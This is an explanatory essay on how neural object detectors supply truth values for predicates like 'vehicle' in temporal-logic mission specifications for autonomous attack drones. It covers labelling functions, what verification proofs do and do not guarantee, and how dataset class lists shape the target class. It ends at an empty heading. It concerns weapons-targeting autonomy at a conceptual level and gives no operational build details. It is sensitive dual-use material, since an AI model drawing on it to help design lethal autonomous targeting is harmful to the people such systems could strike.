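# Neural detectors as predicates in formal mission specifications for weapons

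## Where does a detector enter a mission formula?

A mission specification states in a logical language what a robot has to do. Because the language has an exact meaning, a computer can check a plan against the specification or work out a plan from it. Robotics researchers commonly write these specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of events, according to *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019). The computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced LTL to computing in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. Roboticists later adopted it for machines that must, for example, visit rooms in a certain order and keep out of others.

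An attack is also a sequence of events. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes a military engagement as a "detect-to-engage" sequence, a series of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target (CNAS (2021) gives "kill chain" as the other common name). A very small order of this kind might read "loiter until a vehicle is detected, then engage". To loiter is to circle over an area and wait, and to engage is to attack. In LTL the order becomes:

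(loiter AND NOT engage) UNTIL (vehicle AND engage)

The formula specifies order and timing precisely, but it does not define "vehicle". On a drone with learned target recognition, a neural network determines what counts as a vehicle in each image.

### Reading the formula

The words loiter, engage and vehicle are atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment and do not break down into simpler ones. Here loiter is true while the drone circles over its assigned area, engage is true while it attacks, and vehicle is true while there is a vehicle in front of it. AND and NOT have their ordinary logical meanings. UNTIL is the only operator that deals with time.

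LTL treats a mission as a sequence of steps, each with a list of the atomic propositions that are true at that step. Any proposition not on the list is false at that step. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, call such a sequence a word; many other authors call it a trace. They give the standard definition of UNTIL, in which "A UNTIL B" holds at step i if B holds at some step j, at or after i, and A holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

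For the drone, A is "loiter AND NOT engage" and B is "vehicle AND engage". This trace satisfies the formula:

{loiter}, {loiter}, {loiter, vehicle}, {vehicle, engage}

The drone circles for two steps with nothing there. At the third step a vehicle turns up and the drone keeps circling. The formula permits this. Nothing in it forces an attack at first sight, so a pause for a human to approve the attack would break no rule. At the fourth step the vehicle is still there and the drone attacks. The next trace violates the formula:

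{loiter}, {loiter}, {loiter, engage}

At the third step the drone attacks with no vehicle present. The left side of UNTIL fails because engage is true, and the right side fails because vehicle is false, so the UNTIL condition is violated whatever happens at later steps.

The formula needs two changes before anyone could use it in practice. First, a drone that circles forever without meeting a vehicle violates it, because UNTIL requires its right side to come true eventually. *Complex Mission Optimization for Multiple-UAVs using Linear Temporal Logic* (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2008) uses a weaker operator, "unless", that drops this requirement. Second, the formula places no limit on what happens after the first attack, so a second attack on anything at all would still satisfy it. Adding "ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES vehicle)" fixes this. ALWAYS means "at every step from now on", and EVENTUALLY means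 "at some step from now on". LTL defines "EVENTUALLY B" as "true UNTIL B" and "ALWAYS B" as "NOT EVENTUALLY NOT B". It also has NEXT, which refers to the following step. These repairs change when the drone may attack, but not what "vehicle" means.

### The same formula as a machine

Planning software usually compiles the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that is always in one of a few states and moves between them according to which propositions are true. Three states are enough for the running example. The mission starts in "waiting" and ends in either "done" or "violated", which it cannot leave.

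| What is true at this step | From "waiting", the automaton goes to |
|---|---|
| loiter, without engage (vehicle true or false) | waiting |
| vehicle and engage (loiter true or false) | done |
| engage, without vehicle (loiter true or false) | violated |
| neither loiter nor engage (vehicle true or false) | violated |

LTL deals with infinite sequences, but a mission that reaches "done" has satisfied this formula whatever comes after. Logicians call such formulas co-safe. *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps* (2015) restricts robot tasks to co-safe formulas because a finite trip is then enough to check that the robot has done its job. The drone that circles for ever stays in "waiting".

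The table covers all eight combinations of the three propositions. The combination {loiter, engage} leads to "violated" and {loiter, vehicle, engage} leads to "done", though the drone may fly the same path and release the same weapon in both cases. The forbidden attack and the completed mission differ only in the truth value of "vehicle", which the drone's own movements do not determine.

### Where the truth values come from

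The labelling function, usually written L, links the formula to the world. It takes a state of the system and returns the set of atomic propositions true in that state. Formally, L: X → 2^AP, where X is the set of possible states, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. Tumova and colleagues illustrate it with an office robot whose propositions include lab, kitchen, charger and wifi. As the robot drives away from its charging station, L returns {lab, charger, wifi}, then {lab, wifi}, then {kitchen, wifi}, and so on. Each such sequence either satisfies the LTL specification or violates it.

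In most textbook examples, L is defined by geometry. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, divide the robot's workspace into cells and give each cell a proposition that is true exactly when the robot's position lies inside it. Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications*, treat the proposition and the region as the same thing. The position reading may be off by a few metres, so the robot can get the answer wrong, but the right answer is still well defined. In philosophy, a term's extension is the set of things it is true of. The engineer draws the extension of "in region A" on the map before the mission begins.

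The truth value of "vehicle" depends on the environment, not on the robot's location. Tumova and colleagues point out that "There is a cup on the table" has the same truth value wherever the robot stands, and changes when somebody moves the cup. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues put propositions about the environment in a separate class, "observation propositions". Their labelling function covers only the robot's location, and the truth values of the observation propositions are given from outside as a sequence that the controller must handle. Their example is a sliding door that may be open or closed.

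Kress-Gazit and colleagues address the question more directly, because their robots must react to what they sense. One of their sample orders is "If you see Mika, go to room P3". They reduce every sensor to a yes-or-no signal, and they consider this reasonable even for a vision system, which can have its own software to decide between yes and no. They then assume that the sensors are perfect and leave relaxing that assumption to later research. This is a fair division of labour for a paper on controllers, but it means that the truth of "you see Mika" is settled before it enters the formula. The analysis therefore leaves out any difference between the true label, which is what really holds in the world, and the estimated label, which is what the perception system reports.

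The detector's position is easier to see in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles continuous quantities and explicit time limits. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) turns spoken-style orders into flight plans for drones. Each atomic predicate has the form g(x) ≥ 0, where x is the drone's state, so "Stay above 50 metres" becomes altitude minus 50 ≥ 0. A detector can be written in the same form, as confidence score minus threshold ≥ 0. But while an engineer can write g for altitude in one line, g for "vehicle" is a neural network that takes an image as input and learns its behaviour in training.

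Later work has brought perception into the labelling function. In the 2015 work on semantic maps, L takes as input the robot's state and a map of the objects around it. *Accelerated Labeling of Discrete Abstractions for Autonomous Driving Subject to LTL Specifications* (2018) has a proposition "pedestrian", which is true when the space the car occupies overlaps the region its perception system has assigned to a pedestrian. *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020) defines its propositions over a map whose contents are uncertain. These designs can account for uncertainty about where an object is, and the last can account for perceptual uncertainty more broadly, but each still needs a component that turns sensor data into named objects.

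In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) think the weak step is turning observations into propositions. They describe the learned modules that do this as often costly, brittle and "semantically misaligned". Instead of using named propositions, they compare the current image with reference images by measuring the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them. A predicate is then true when the current image is close enough to the examples. This would be an odd way for a commander to write an order, but arguably a more transparent one, since any learned detector also generalises from examples.

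Grounding connects a symbol to something in the world that makes it true or false. In *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL*, Hsiung, Mehta and colleagues (2021) describe grounding, which maps a word to objects, as the inverse of labelling, which maps the state of the world to words. Their system can build formulas about objects absent from its training examples, provided someone supplies accurate groundings.

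### Two kinds of detector

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes around objects, each with a class name and a confidence score. The mission software treats the atomic proposition "vehicle" as true when a box with that name scores above a set confidence threshold. The proposition is then a learned predicate, meaning that its truth value comes from a trained network.

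A closed-list detector can report only the classes it was trained on. If the list has "car" and "truck" but no "tractor", the detector will either label a tractor as a car or truck or not report it.

An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and the name of a class as inputs. An operator can type "tractor" at run time, even if no predefined list of classes includes it, and the network returns boxes around whatever it matches to that word.

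### From the order to the action

Suppose an officer states the drone order in words. A person or a program translates it into the formula, and a compiler turns the formula into the automaton, which starts in "waiting". As the drone circles, the detector processes a camera frame and returns one box labeled "vehicle" with a score of 0.83. This is above the threshold of 0.60 (both numbers are invented), so vehicle becomes true. The automaton can move to "done" only when vehicle and engage are true together. The controller now has the drone attack, which makes engage true, and the automaton moves to "done". If the box had contained a tractor or a market stall but had the same label and score, every later stage would have run the same way.

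Software can already do the translation on very small hardware. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) describe a translator they built that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. It turns "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" into EVENTUALLY street_5 AND ALWAYS NOT parking_lot_2. They stress that its output, though always a well-formed formula, may still differ from what the user meant. They count a translation as correct when it is logically equivalent to the intended formula. By that test, "vehicle" is correct if it is in the right place in the formula. The translator uses place names that the system already has or copies them from the instruction, so a noun can pass from the order into the formula without any person or program defining what it covers.

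A robot at Brown University has followed orders using a detector and a mission formula, with toys and furniture in place of targets. In *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024) gave it orders such as bringing a green plush toy to a whiteboard while watching out for another robot. A large language model translated each order into LTL in two passes, first writing a rough formula about objects and then a finer one with predicates for the robot's skills: near, pick and release. An open-vocabulary detector searched images the robot had already collected for the things named in the order, and software placed them on a three-dimensional map. The formula became an automaton, and a planner found a route through it. The system succeeded on 79% of complex instructions, compared with 38% for each of two other approaches that let a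 language model plan or write code directly.

Quartey and colleagues let the user read the formula back in plain English and correct it in a dialogue. Their check on the detector is weaker, although they name its misclassifications as the main source of error in the step that locates objects. Users can notice errors in the finished map but have no interactive way to correct them. In a later thesis, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) separates the problem of whether the robot understood what the user meant from the problem of whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality.

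In a faster-moving system, the detector can start a task by itself. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 40 rescue robots in a chemical plant. In one episode, a drone's onboard recognition module detected a fire 25 seconds into the run, and within another 12 seconds the software had two possible plans for putting it out. Temporal logic kept the steps of each task in a permitted order, but it did not cover perception. A human operator made 140 inputs over the 11-minute mission, and the most frequent kind concerned perception, such as identifying or confirming a feature. This was a single simulation of rescue work, with no enemy trying to fool the cameras.

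### Who writes missions this way

Researchers write most formal specifications. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) found in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that such specifications are not very widespread in industry, where engineers still tend to describe intended behaviour in careful prose. Formal methods have succeeded mainly in safety-critical designs, including a driverless airport shuttle.

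Military use has long been proposed. Karaman and Frazzoli, whose work had US Air Force funding, tested their planner on a simulated rescue of a unit pinned down in a city. The mission was to destroy enemy group T3 and either T1 or T2. Two missile sites protected some of the groups, and the planner could choose from four vehicles with different abilities. It handled the logic well. When they slowed one vehicle from 12 to 10 miles per hour, the best plan used two others instead, one of which had to destroy a missile site before its partner could approach. But T1, T2 and T3 were points on a map from the start, so the planner did not have to recognise anything. The method also assumes that each proposition starts false and becomes true at most once. One of their examples is a drone having classified a target, so a classification, once made, would stand for the rest of the mission.

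In 2014 Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, in *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for surveillance drones. Humphrey worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Their propositions are drone positions, such as "drone 1 is at waypoint 3", and their restricted zones are sets of map points. They said the use of formal specifications to plan drone missions was "in its infancy". The U.S. Air Force states in *autonomy in congested areas* that it needs autonomous systems that can carry out high-level mission plans "with verifiable assurances" in uncertain, adversarial surroundings, but this is a research interest rather than a product. There is little public evidence that any fielded weapon takes its orders in temporal logic, and armed forces publish little about the software in their weapons.

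The same problem arises in any notation. If an ordinary line of code permits an attack when "vehicle" is true, the detector still supplies that truth value. LTL makes this dependence easier to see because the rest of the formula is so exact. In debates about law, the pattern of sensor signals that triggers a weapon to apply force is called the target profile. It may differ from the target class, the category of objects that the commander means to allow as targets.

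An officer who approves the running formula fixes the target class in name, because the word will be "vehicle" for the whole mission. If nobody alters the network, the threshold or the way the software uses them, the class is also fixed in rule, since the same decision function applies to every image. But the officer presumably cares whether the class is fixed in extension, meaning that the real objects that make the predicate true are the ones the officer had in mind. Can a formal mission specification keep the class fixed in that sense when a neural network determines which objects belong to it?

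## What does a proof about the formula guarantee?

A proof about the drone's formula guarantees that every run satisfies the formula under the labels the mission software receives, but not that those labels are true. If the detector reports a vehicle where there is only a market stall, the drone may attack the stall even though the proof is correct.

### How the proof works

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The output is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. Controller synthesis uses much the same inputs, but the computer searches for a controller that makes the answer yes.

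For LTL the standard synthesis method has four steps, which Tumova and colleagues set out:

1. Software translates the formula into an automaton.
2. It combines the automaton with a finite model of the robot. Each state of the combined machine is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the robot and q a state of the automaton.
3. It searches the combined machine for a path that the automaton accepts.
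4. It reads the robot's actions off that path.

In step 2, when the robot is in state s, the labelling function L gives the labels L(s), which determine the automaton's next state from q. The rest is a graph search, in which "vehicle" is either true or false.

The drone's case is small enough to prove by hand. Take the version of the formula with "unless", which allows a patrol that never finds a vehicle. Suppose the controller circles at every step, except that it may attack when the detector reports a vehicle. The automaton starts in "waiting". If the detector reports nothing, the drone circles and the automaton stays in "waiting". If the detector reports a vehicle, the drone either circles, and the automaton stays in "waiting", or attacks, and the automaton moves to "done". These are the only cases, so no run can reach "violated". This proof is complete and covers every sequence of reports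 the detector could produce, including absurd ones.

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues require their controller to satisfy the specification with probability one for every sequence of observation propositions that the environment might supply. Another common form of guarantee depends on explicit assumptions. In GR(1), a fragment of LTL, designers write their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings as one formula and the goal as another, and the software finds a controller for which the assumptions imply the goal, as Tumova and colleagues explain. One of those assumptions could be that the detector is right. But an implication is true whenever its left side is false, so if the detector is wrong, the theorem still holds but doesn't guarantee that the robot will achieve the goal.

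### True labels and estimated labels

Let L be the true labelling function and L' the estimated one, which depends on the camera and the network. Each flight of the drone has one trace under L and another under L', and the proof is about the trace under L'.

The result carries over to L if L and L' agree at every step on every proposition in the formula, because satisfaction depends only on those values. For the running formula, less agreement is enough, because the value of "vehicle" affects its automaton only at the step where the drone attacks. So if the software correctly labels the drone's own circling and attacking, a flight that completes the mission under L' also completes it under L exactly when a vehicle is actually present when the drone attacks.

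Here is a flight for which that fails:

| Step | What happens | Estimated labels (L') | True labels (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drone circles over an empty road | {loiter} | {loiter} |
| 1 | It circles over a market stall, which the detector reports as a vehicle | {loiter, vehicle} | {loiter} |
| 2 | It attacks the stall | {vehicle, engage} | {engage} |

Under L' the automaton goes from "waiting" to "done", and the flight satisfies the formula. Under L it goes from "waiting" to "violated". The false report at step 1 did no harm by itself, and a missed truck at that step would only have delayed the attack. A missed detection is the dangerous error in a formula meant to protect something, such as "ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES NOT ambulance)".

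The mission software also loses information about how uncertain each label was. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) describes an earlier planner that uses a user-set threshold to turn probabilistic labels into certain ones. The planner ignores labels below the threshold and treats all those above it alike. With a threshold of 0.60, boxes that score 0.61 and 0.99 give the formula the same truth value.

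In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) train simulated robot arms and drones to follow LTL orders. They assume the labels are true, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume perfect sensors, but acknowledge that a real robot would have to estimate them through perception.

The text of a formula does not show which labels it is about. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025) make this point in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, where a run is a full record of the robot's true states, actions and observations, and a task is the set of runs that count as success. Two formulas with identical symbols can have different groundings, so that one is about the true state of the world and the other is about the states the robot considers possible.

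They also ask which tasks can still be stated after part of the record is discarded. A task can be stated in terms of actions and observations only if no successful run has the same actions and observations as a failed one. Their example is a robot without sensors that may start anywhere in a corridor of ten cells and has to visit cell 1. In terms of true states, the task is "EVENTUALLY cell 1". If the robot moves right at every step, it completes the task when it starts in cell 1 but not when it starts in cell 2. The record of its actions is the same in both cases, so no formula over that record can distinguish them.

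The same test applies to the drone. Suppose two flights produce identical images and identical actions, one over a truck and the other over a good inflatable copy of a truck. Under the order "attack only a real truck", one flight succeeds and the other fails, so no formula about only the drone's actions and observations can express that order. Writing it in terms of the drone's beliefs would not help, since Sakçak and colleagues prove that any LTL formula about those beliefs has an equivalent about actions and observations. A single pair of lookalike flights is enough to fail the test, however rare such pairs are, so the result limits what an on-board formula can mean but does not show how often a detector errs.

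### Three senses of "fixed"

L and L' can differ, so it matters whether the target class is fixed in name (the same word), in rule (the same decision function) or in extension (the real objects the commander meant).

A proof about the formula uses only the name of the detector predicate. Suppose a maintenance crew loads new weights (the numbers a network learns in training), and a tractor that scored about 0.40 under the old weights now scores about 0.75 (both numbers are invented). With the threshold at 0.60, the drone could not attack a tractor before the update but can attack one afterward. The formula and the automaton are unchanged, and so is the proof by cases, which does not refer to the weights. An inspector who reran the verification after the update would get the same positive result.

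Even when the rule is fixed, its extension can change, because the rule applies to images, and an image depends on angle, light and weather as well as on the object. A truck that scores 0.80 from the side in sunshine might score 0.50 from above in rain, so the set of objects that count as vehicles can shift from hour to hour with no change to the software. Freezing the network is also not always safer, since new weights that stop the detector from reporting market stalls as vehicles bring the extension closer to what the commander meant.

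Seshia and colleagues recognized early on that anyone verifying a learning system must either account for later changes in the learner or repeat the verification as it changes. The repeat verification would have to check the network, because there is nothing new to check in the formula. One property it could check appears in *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying machine learning models. The property requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for every permitted input. If the old and new detectors met such a condition, the overnight change could move scores only slightly.

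The paper's example has five input numbers, though, while a camera image has thousands or millions. In 2025 Alberti and colleagues wrote that the field's standard specification language could not express properties of several networks at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a new version of the language, released that year, can declare more than one network. Even a successful proof of this kind would show only that the new rule is close to the old one. If the old detector reported tractors as vehicles, the new one may too.

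### Why "vehicle" has no formal definition

To close the gap by proving the network itself correct, an engineer would have to prove a property like "the network outputs 'vehicle' exactly when the image shows a vehicle". The proof would require a mathematical definition of "the image shows a vehicle".

A dictionary definition does not fully specify what a detector should recognize. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of "pedestrian", which Merriam-Webster defines as a person going on foot. "Person" then needs a definition, and each further definition introduces new words that need their own. Logical notation has the same problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a formula that defines a pedestrian by legs, arms, torso and head, but argues that nobody can completely specify "leg" in terms of pixels either. Defining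 "vehicle" by wheels, tracks and a hull would fail for the same reason.

Building a definition up from pixels is no easier. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which. To state formally that a system has found all the pedestrians in an image, one would already have to know whether there are pedestrians in it and where. A formula that picked out exactly the images of vehicles would be a perfect detector, so nobody would need to train a network. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because engineers turn to machine learning when they cannot write the definition down, but verification requires that definition.

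The usual fallback is human judgement. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) defines the ideal image classifier as one that assigns the labels a person would. People can apply this standard to a given photograph, but it is not a formula, and they disagree about hard cases. The commander's word is probably also harder to apply than "pedestrian". An officer who says "vehicle" probably means a military vehicle in enemy use, and a picture often doesn't show who is using a truck.

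Some researchers get around the missing definition by generating the images themselves. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) does this for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. The researchers trained a second network to draw the camera image for any given distance and angle, so they knew the right answer for every image. They then divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and had a solver try to prove, for each cell, that the estimate stays within 0.25 metres of the true distance. The resulting proofs cover infinitely many images, but only images drawn by the second network, which were 16 by 16 pixels in black and white. *CAMUS* proposes using a simulator in the same role, so a pedestrian is whatever the simulator renders as one. For the drone, somebody would have to build a generator that covers vehicles and everything that resembles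 them, and would still have to decide what counts as a vehicle when building it.

### What engineers verify instead

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. Alberti and colleagues define a network f as locally robust at an image x if f(x') = f(x) for every image x' within a small distance ε of x. In practice, the verifier takes one photograph, lets every pixel vary slightly, and tries to prove that no combination of these changes alters the output.

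Local robustness is useful protection against an enemy who tampers slightly with an image, but it does not guarantee that the network is right. A network that reports a tractor in a photograph as a vehicle, and keeps doing so under every small change to the image, is locally robust at that photograph. Serrano and colleagues note that the property does not indicate the kinds of images on which a network is likely to be correct.

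One group of the 3,618 problems in the 2026 verification competition used two small vision transformers (a type of image network). The tools had 100 seconds to prove that an image's classification would stay the same if any of its pixels changed by one brightness level in 255. The two networks correctly classify only about 60% and 62% of unaltered test images. A tool can therefore prove robustness for a network that misclassifies roughly two images in five.

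Detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they return boxes as well as class names. The competition's main detector problem uses a shrunken version of the YOLO detector on 52-by-52-pixel images, and checks only whether the detector still finds the same object after a small disturbance. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors robust, describes formal verification of object detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

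The alternative to proof is measurement. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, start from a ground-truth function f, which gives the right label for every input x, and an operational profile, which gives the probability Op(x) of meeting x in use. The error of a network N is then

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · Op(x)

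where 1[…] is 1 if the network is wrong about x and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the chance of a wrong answer on the next input. For most inputs nobody has f written down, but people can label a sample. This is how a class without a definition can still have an error rate. The formula also leaves room for disagreement: if one person labels an image "truck" and others label it "tractor", some error remains that no amount of training removes.

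Bensalem and colleagues consider a guarantee of the form P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ achievable, meaning that the error is at most ε with confidence above 1 − δ. For example, with ε at 1% and δ at 5%, 299 independent test images, all classified correctly, would support the claim, because if the true error were above 1%, the chance of getting them all right would be below 0.99^299, which is just under 5%. However, the images have to come from the operational profile, which for a drone means the places, seasons and enemy tricks it will actually meet. Nobody can photograph those in advance, and the enemy has good reason to change them.

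For this reason Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a runtime monitor that compares each new input with recorded cases in which the network was right or wrong, and rejects inputs that resemble the failures. They would attach one statistical bound to each group of recorded cases and another to the share of future inputs that the monitor can judge with confidence. They leave combining the two into a single guarantee for later work. They consider a deterministic guarantee, with no failures at all, infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. For the drone's formula, the best available premise is therefore that the predicate "vehicle" is right with high probability in conditions like those of the test. A yes-or-no proof can use this premise only if someone restates its conclusion in terms of probability too.

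### Doesn't every predicate depend on a sensor?

A sceptic can reply that L' can differ from L for every predicate, so there is no reason to single out "vehicle" because a neural network detects it. "In region A" depends on a satellite receiver, which can drift and which an enemy can jam. A weapon that homes on radar depends on a receiver that measures frequency. Bensalem and colleagues themselves cite a specification for an unmanned aircraft with the proposition "horizontal Intruder Distance > 250", which makes no allowance for a wrong distance reading. The robot in the corridor shows that even "has visited cell 1" cannot be evaluated without the right sensor.

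The objection is right that every proof about a robot is conditional on its sensors, including a proof that relies on a geofence (a boundary drawn on a map). But some of these conditions are easier to test and leave a margin for than others. Suppose a weapon may attack only emitters between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz. An engineer can read those two numbers, feed the receiver a test signal at 3.15 gigahertz and see whether it reacts. The designer can also measure the error and leave a margin for it. For example, a geofence drawn 100 metres inside the permitted area tolerates a position error of up to 100 metres. There is no such measure of how far outside the class "vehicle" a tractor lies. A frozen network is also a written rule, in the sense that its weights are in a file, but nobody can tell from reading the file which objects the network will accept.

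This reply works fully for the geofence, because the commander meant "inside this area" and the line on the map expresses that. It works only partly for the radar band. The commander presumably meant enemy air-defence radars, but merchant ships carry navigation radars that transmit between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz. The written numbers fix the target profile, so anyone can inspect and dispute it before the mission, but they don't make it match the target class. A written boundary also doesn't prevent deception, because an enemy can fake satellite signals and make the drone miscalculate its position without changing the line on the map.

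Predicates that aren't learned can also be wrong, but a learned predicate has no definition of correctness separate from the detector. People can therefore compare the detector with human labels on a sample, but they cannot check it against a defined boundary.

### What survives a bad detector

Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding the missing definition altogether. In their example, the specification for a self-driving car requires it to keep a minimum distance from any object, so it does not matter whether the car's network can tell a pedestrian from a post. An order to attack vehicles resists this treatment, because the class is the point of the order. Much of the rest of the order does not need the class, however:

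| Limit | In LTL | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside the area | ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES in_area) | The position reading |
| Attack only in the permitted period | ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES in_period) | The clock |
| No attack before approval | (NOT engage) UNLESS approved | The record of the approval |
| At most one attack | ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES NEXT ALWAYS NOT engage) | The weapon's own release signal |

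None of these formulas contains "vehicle". If the right-hand column holds, L and L' agree on every proposition in them, so a proof under L' is also a proof under L, even if the detector is useless or an enemy controls it. The premises about the clock and the release signal are arguably the safest of the four because both are inside the drone, while the position reading is more exposed.

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues demonstrate a guarantee of this kind for movement. Their simulated robot stays clear of the walls whatever sequence of outside signals it receives, as long as disturbances such as a push stay within a stated bound and the model of its motion is accurate. These two conditions are also premises, but an engineer can write them down and measure them.

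The proof does not guarantee goals that involve the class, because the detector can be wrong. "EVENTUALLY (vehicle AND engage)" fails if the detector misses every vehicle, and no controller can make up for that. The four limits still restrict what a bad detector can cause. If they all hold and the detector reports every object as a vehicle, there is at most one attack, inside the area, within the period and after an approval. That may be nearly all the protection a commander needs over open sea with a single ship in it. Over a town, any object in the town could still be attacked, and the approval adds protection only if the person who gives it looks at more than the detector's box.

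## What fixes the target class in a detector trained on a set list?

Within limits like those, the detector determines which objects the drone may attack. In a closed-list detector, what counts as a "vehicle" depends on several steps, any of which can add or exclude real objects. People write rules for labelling photographs and choose which photographs to label. Training turns the labelled photographs into a scoring function, and engineers then adjust its output with a few settings.

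### The labelling guide

To prepare the training data, annotators draw boxes around objects in photographs and label each box with a class name from a list. A labelling guide contains the list and the rules for hard cases.

The class lists differ a good deal, even for images taken from above. *DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017) describes a collection of aerial images whose classes experts chose based on how common an object is and how much it matters in applications. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) presents satellite images with 60 classes, most of them grouped under parent classes. *Vision Meets Drones* (2018) introduces VisDrone, a collection of drone footage, and *MMOT* (2025) introduces another, made for tracking.

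| Dataset | Classes for land vehicles | A case at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| xView, by Lam and colleagues | Passenger vehicle, truck, railway vehicle and engineering vehicle, with finer classes below them | An excavator is an engineering vehicle |
| DOTA, by Xia and colleagues | Small vehicle, large vehicle | Helicopters have a class of their own |
| VisDrone, from *Vision Meets Drones* | Car, van, bus, truck, motor, bicycle, tricycle, awning-tricycle | Forklift trucks and tankers do not count in the scoring |
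| *MMOT* | "Vehicle" covers car, van, truck and bus | A tricycle comes under "bicycle" |

An excavator counts as a vehicle in xView but fits none of the eight classes in *MMOT*. Classes also differ between datasets of street-level images. According to *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025), the single vehicle class in one well-known driving dataset covers five classes in a second and nine in a third.

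Labelling guides also cover cases that a commander would be unlikely to consider. *A Large Scale Urban Surveillance Video Dataset for Multiple-Object Tracking* (2019) treats a parked, riderless cycle as background, but labels a cycle and its rider together as one object in its own class. It also labels both pickups and fire engines as "truck". For xView, annotators labelled every object unless less than about 20% of it was visible, so whether they labelled a truck under trees depended on how much of it the trees covered.

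Somebody also has to write the conversion from class names to the single proposition "vehicle". Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* to test civilian-trained detectors on military footage. From one list of 365 everyday classes, they counted 26 as vehicles, including tricycles, ambulances and hot-air balloons. From VisDrone they kept only car, van, truck and bus, so a tricycle was a vehicle under one conversion but not the other. This is harmless in a benchmark, and they point out that a human operator would still have to judge the threat. It could be disastrous on a drone with the safeguard "ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES NOT ambulance)", because if the software kept only the merged class, "ambulance" would never be true and the safeguard would never block an attack.

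Merging classes can add unwanted objects to the target class. *Joint-SRVDNet* (2020) combined six DOTA classes into one called "vehicle", and the six it lists include storage tanks, perhaps by oversight.

### The training images

The network learns from the boxes that annotators drew, not from the annotation guide, and the boxes don't always follow the guide. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), people who build such systems blame unclear guidelines when annotators label the same thing differently. One had used an American class list without trams. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) finds missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong class names in standard test sets, and adds that there is no single definition of a label error.

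xView had three rounds of quality control, which is more than many datasets get. In the last round, experts labelled a sample of each batch themselves and compared the results. A batch passed if it contained 95% of the experts' boxes and if 75% of its own boxes matched one of theirs. So up to a quarter of the boxes in an accepted batch could disagree with the experts about what was there or where.

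The number and variety of examples matter as well. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) counts 210,938 small cars in xView and 17 objects labelled "railway vehicle". Listing a class also doesn't guarantee that the detector's extension will include it. Lam and colleagues had more than a thousand examples of pickup trucks, yet every version of the detector they trained scored below 1% on that class. An officer who read the list would have thought the detector could report pickups.

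Most of the pictures also come from a few parts of the world. The German Aerospace Center says in *XWHEEL dataset for vehicle detection in the Global South from aerial imagery* that detectors built on images from the global North are of limited use in the South, where the number and types of vehicles differ. To help fill one gap, *VME* (2025) provides more than 100,000 labelled vehicles from 54 Middle Eastern cities. Pictures of military vehicles are scarcer still. In *Training embedded DNN-based military vehicle detectors for aerial applications with few images*, Pichler and Hueber (2024) use generative AI to help create training pictures for airborne guidance systems, so what the detector counts as a military vehicle depends partly on the generated pictures.

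### From scores to a truth value

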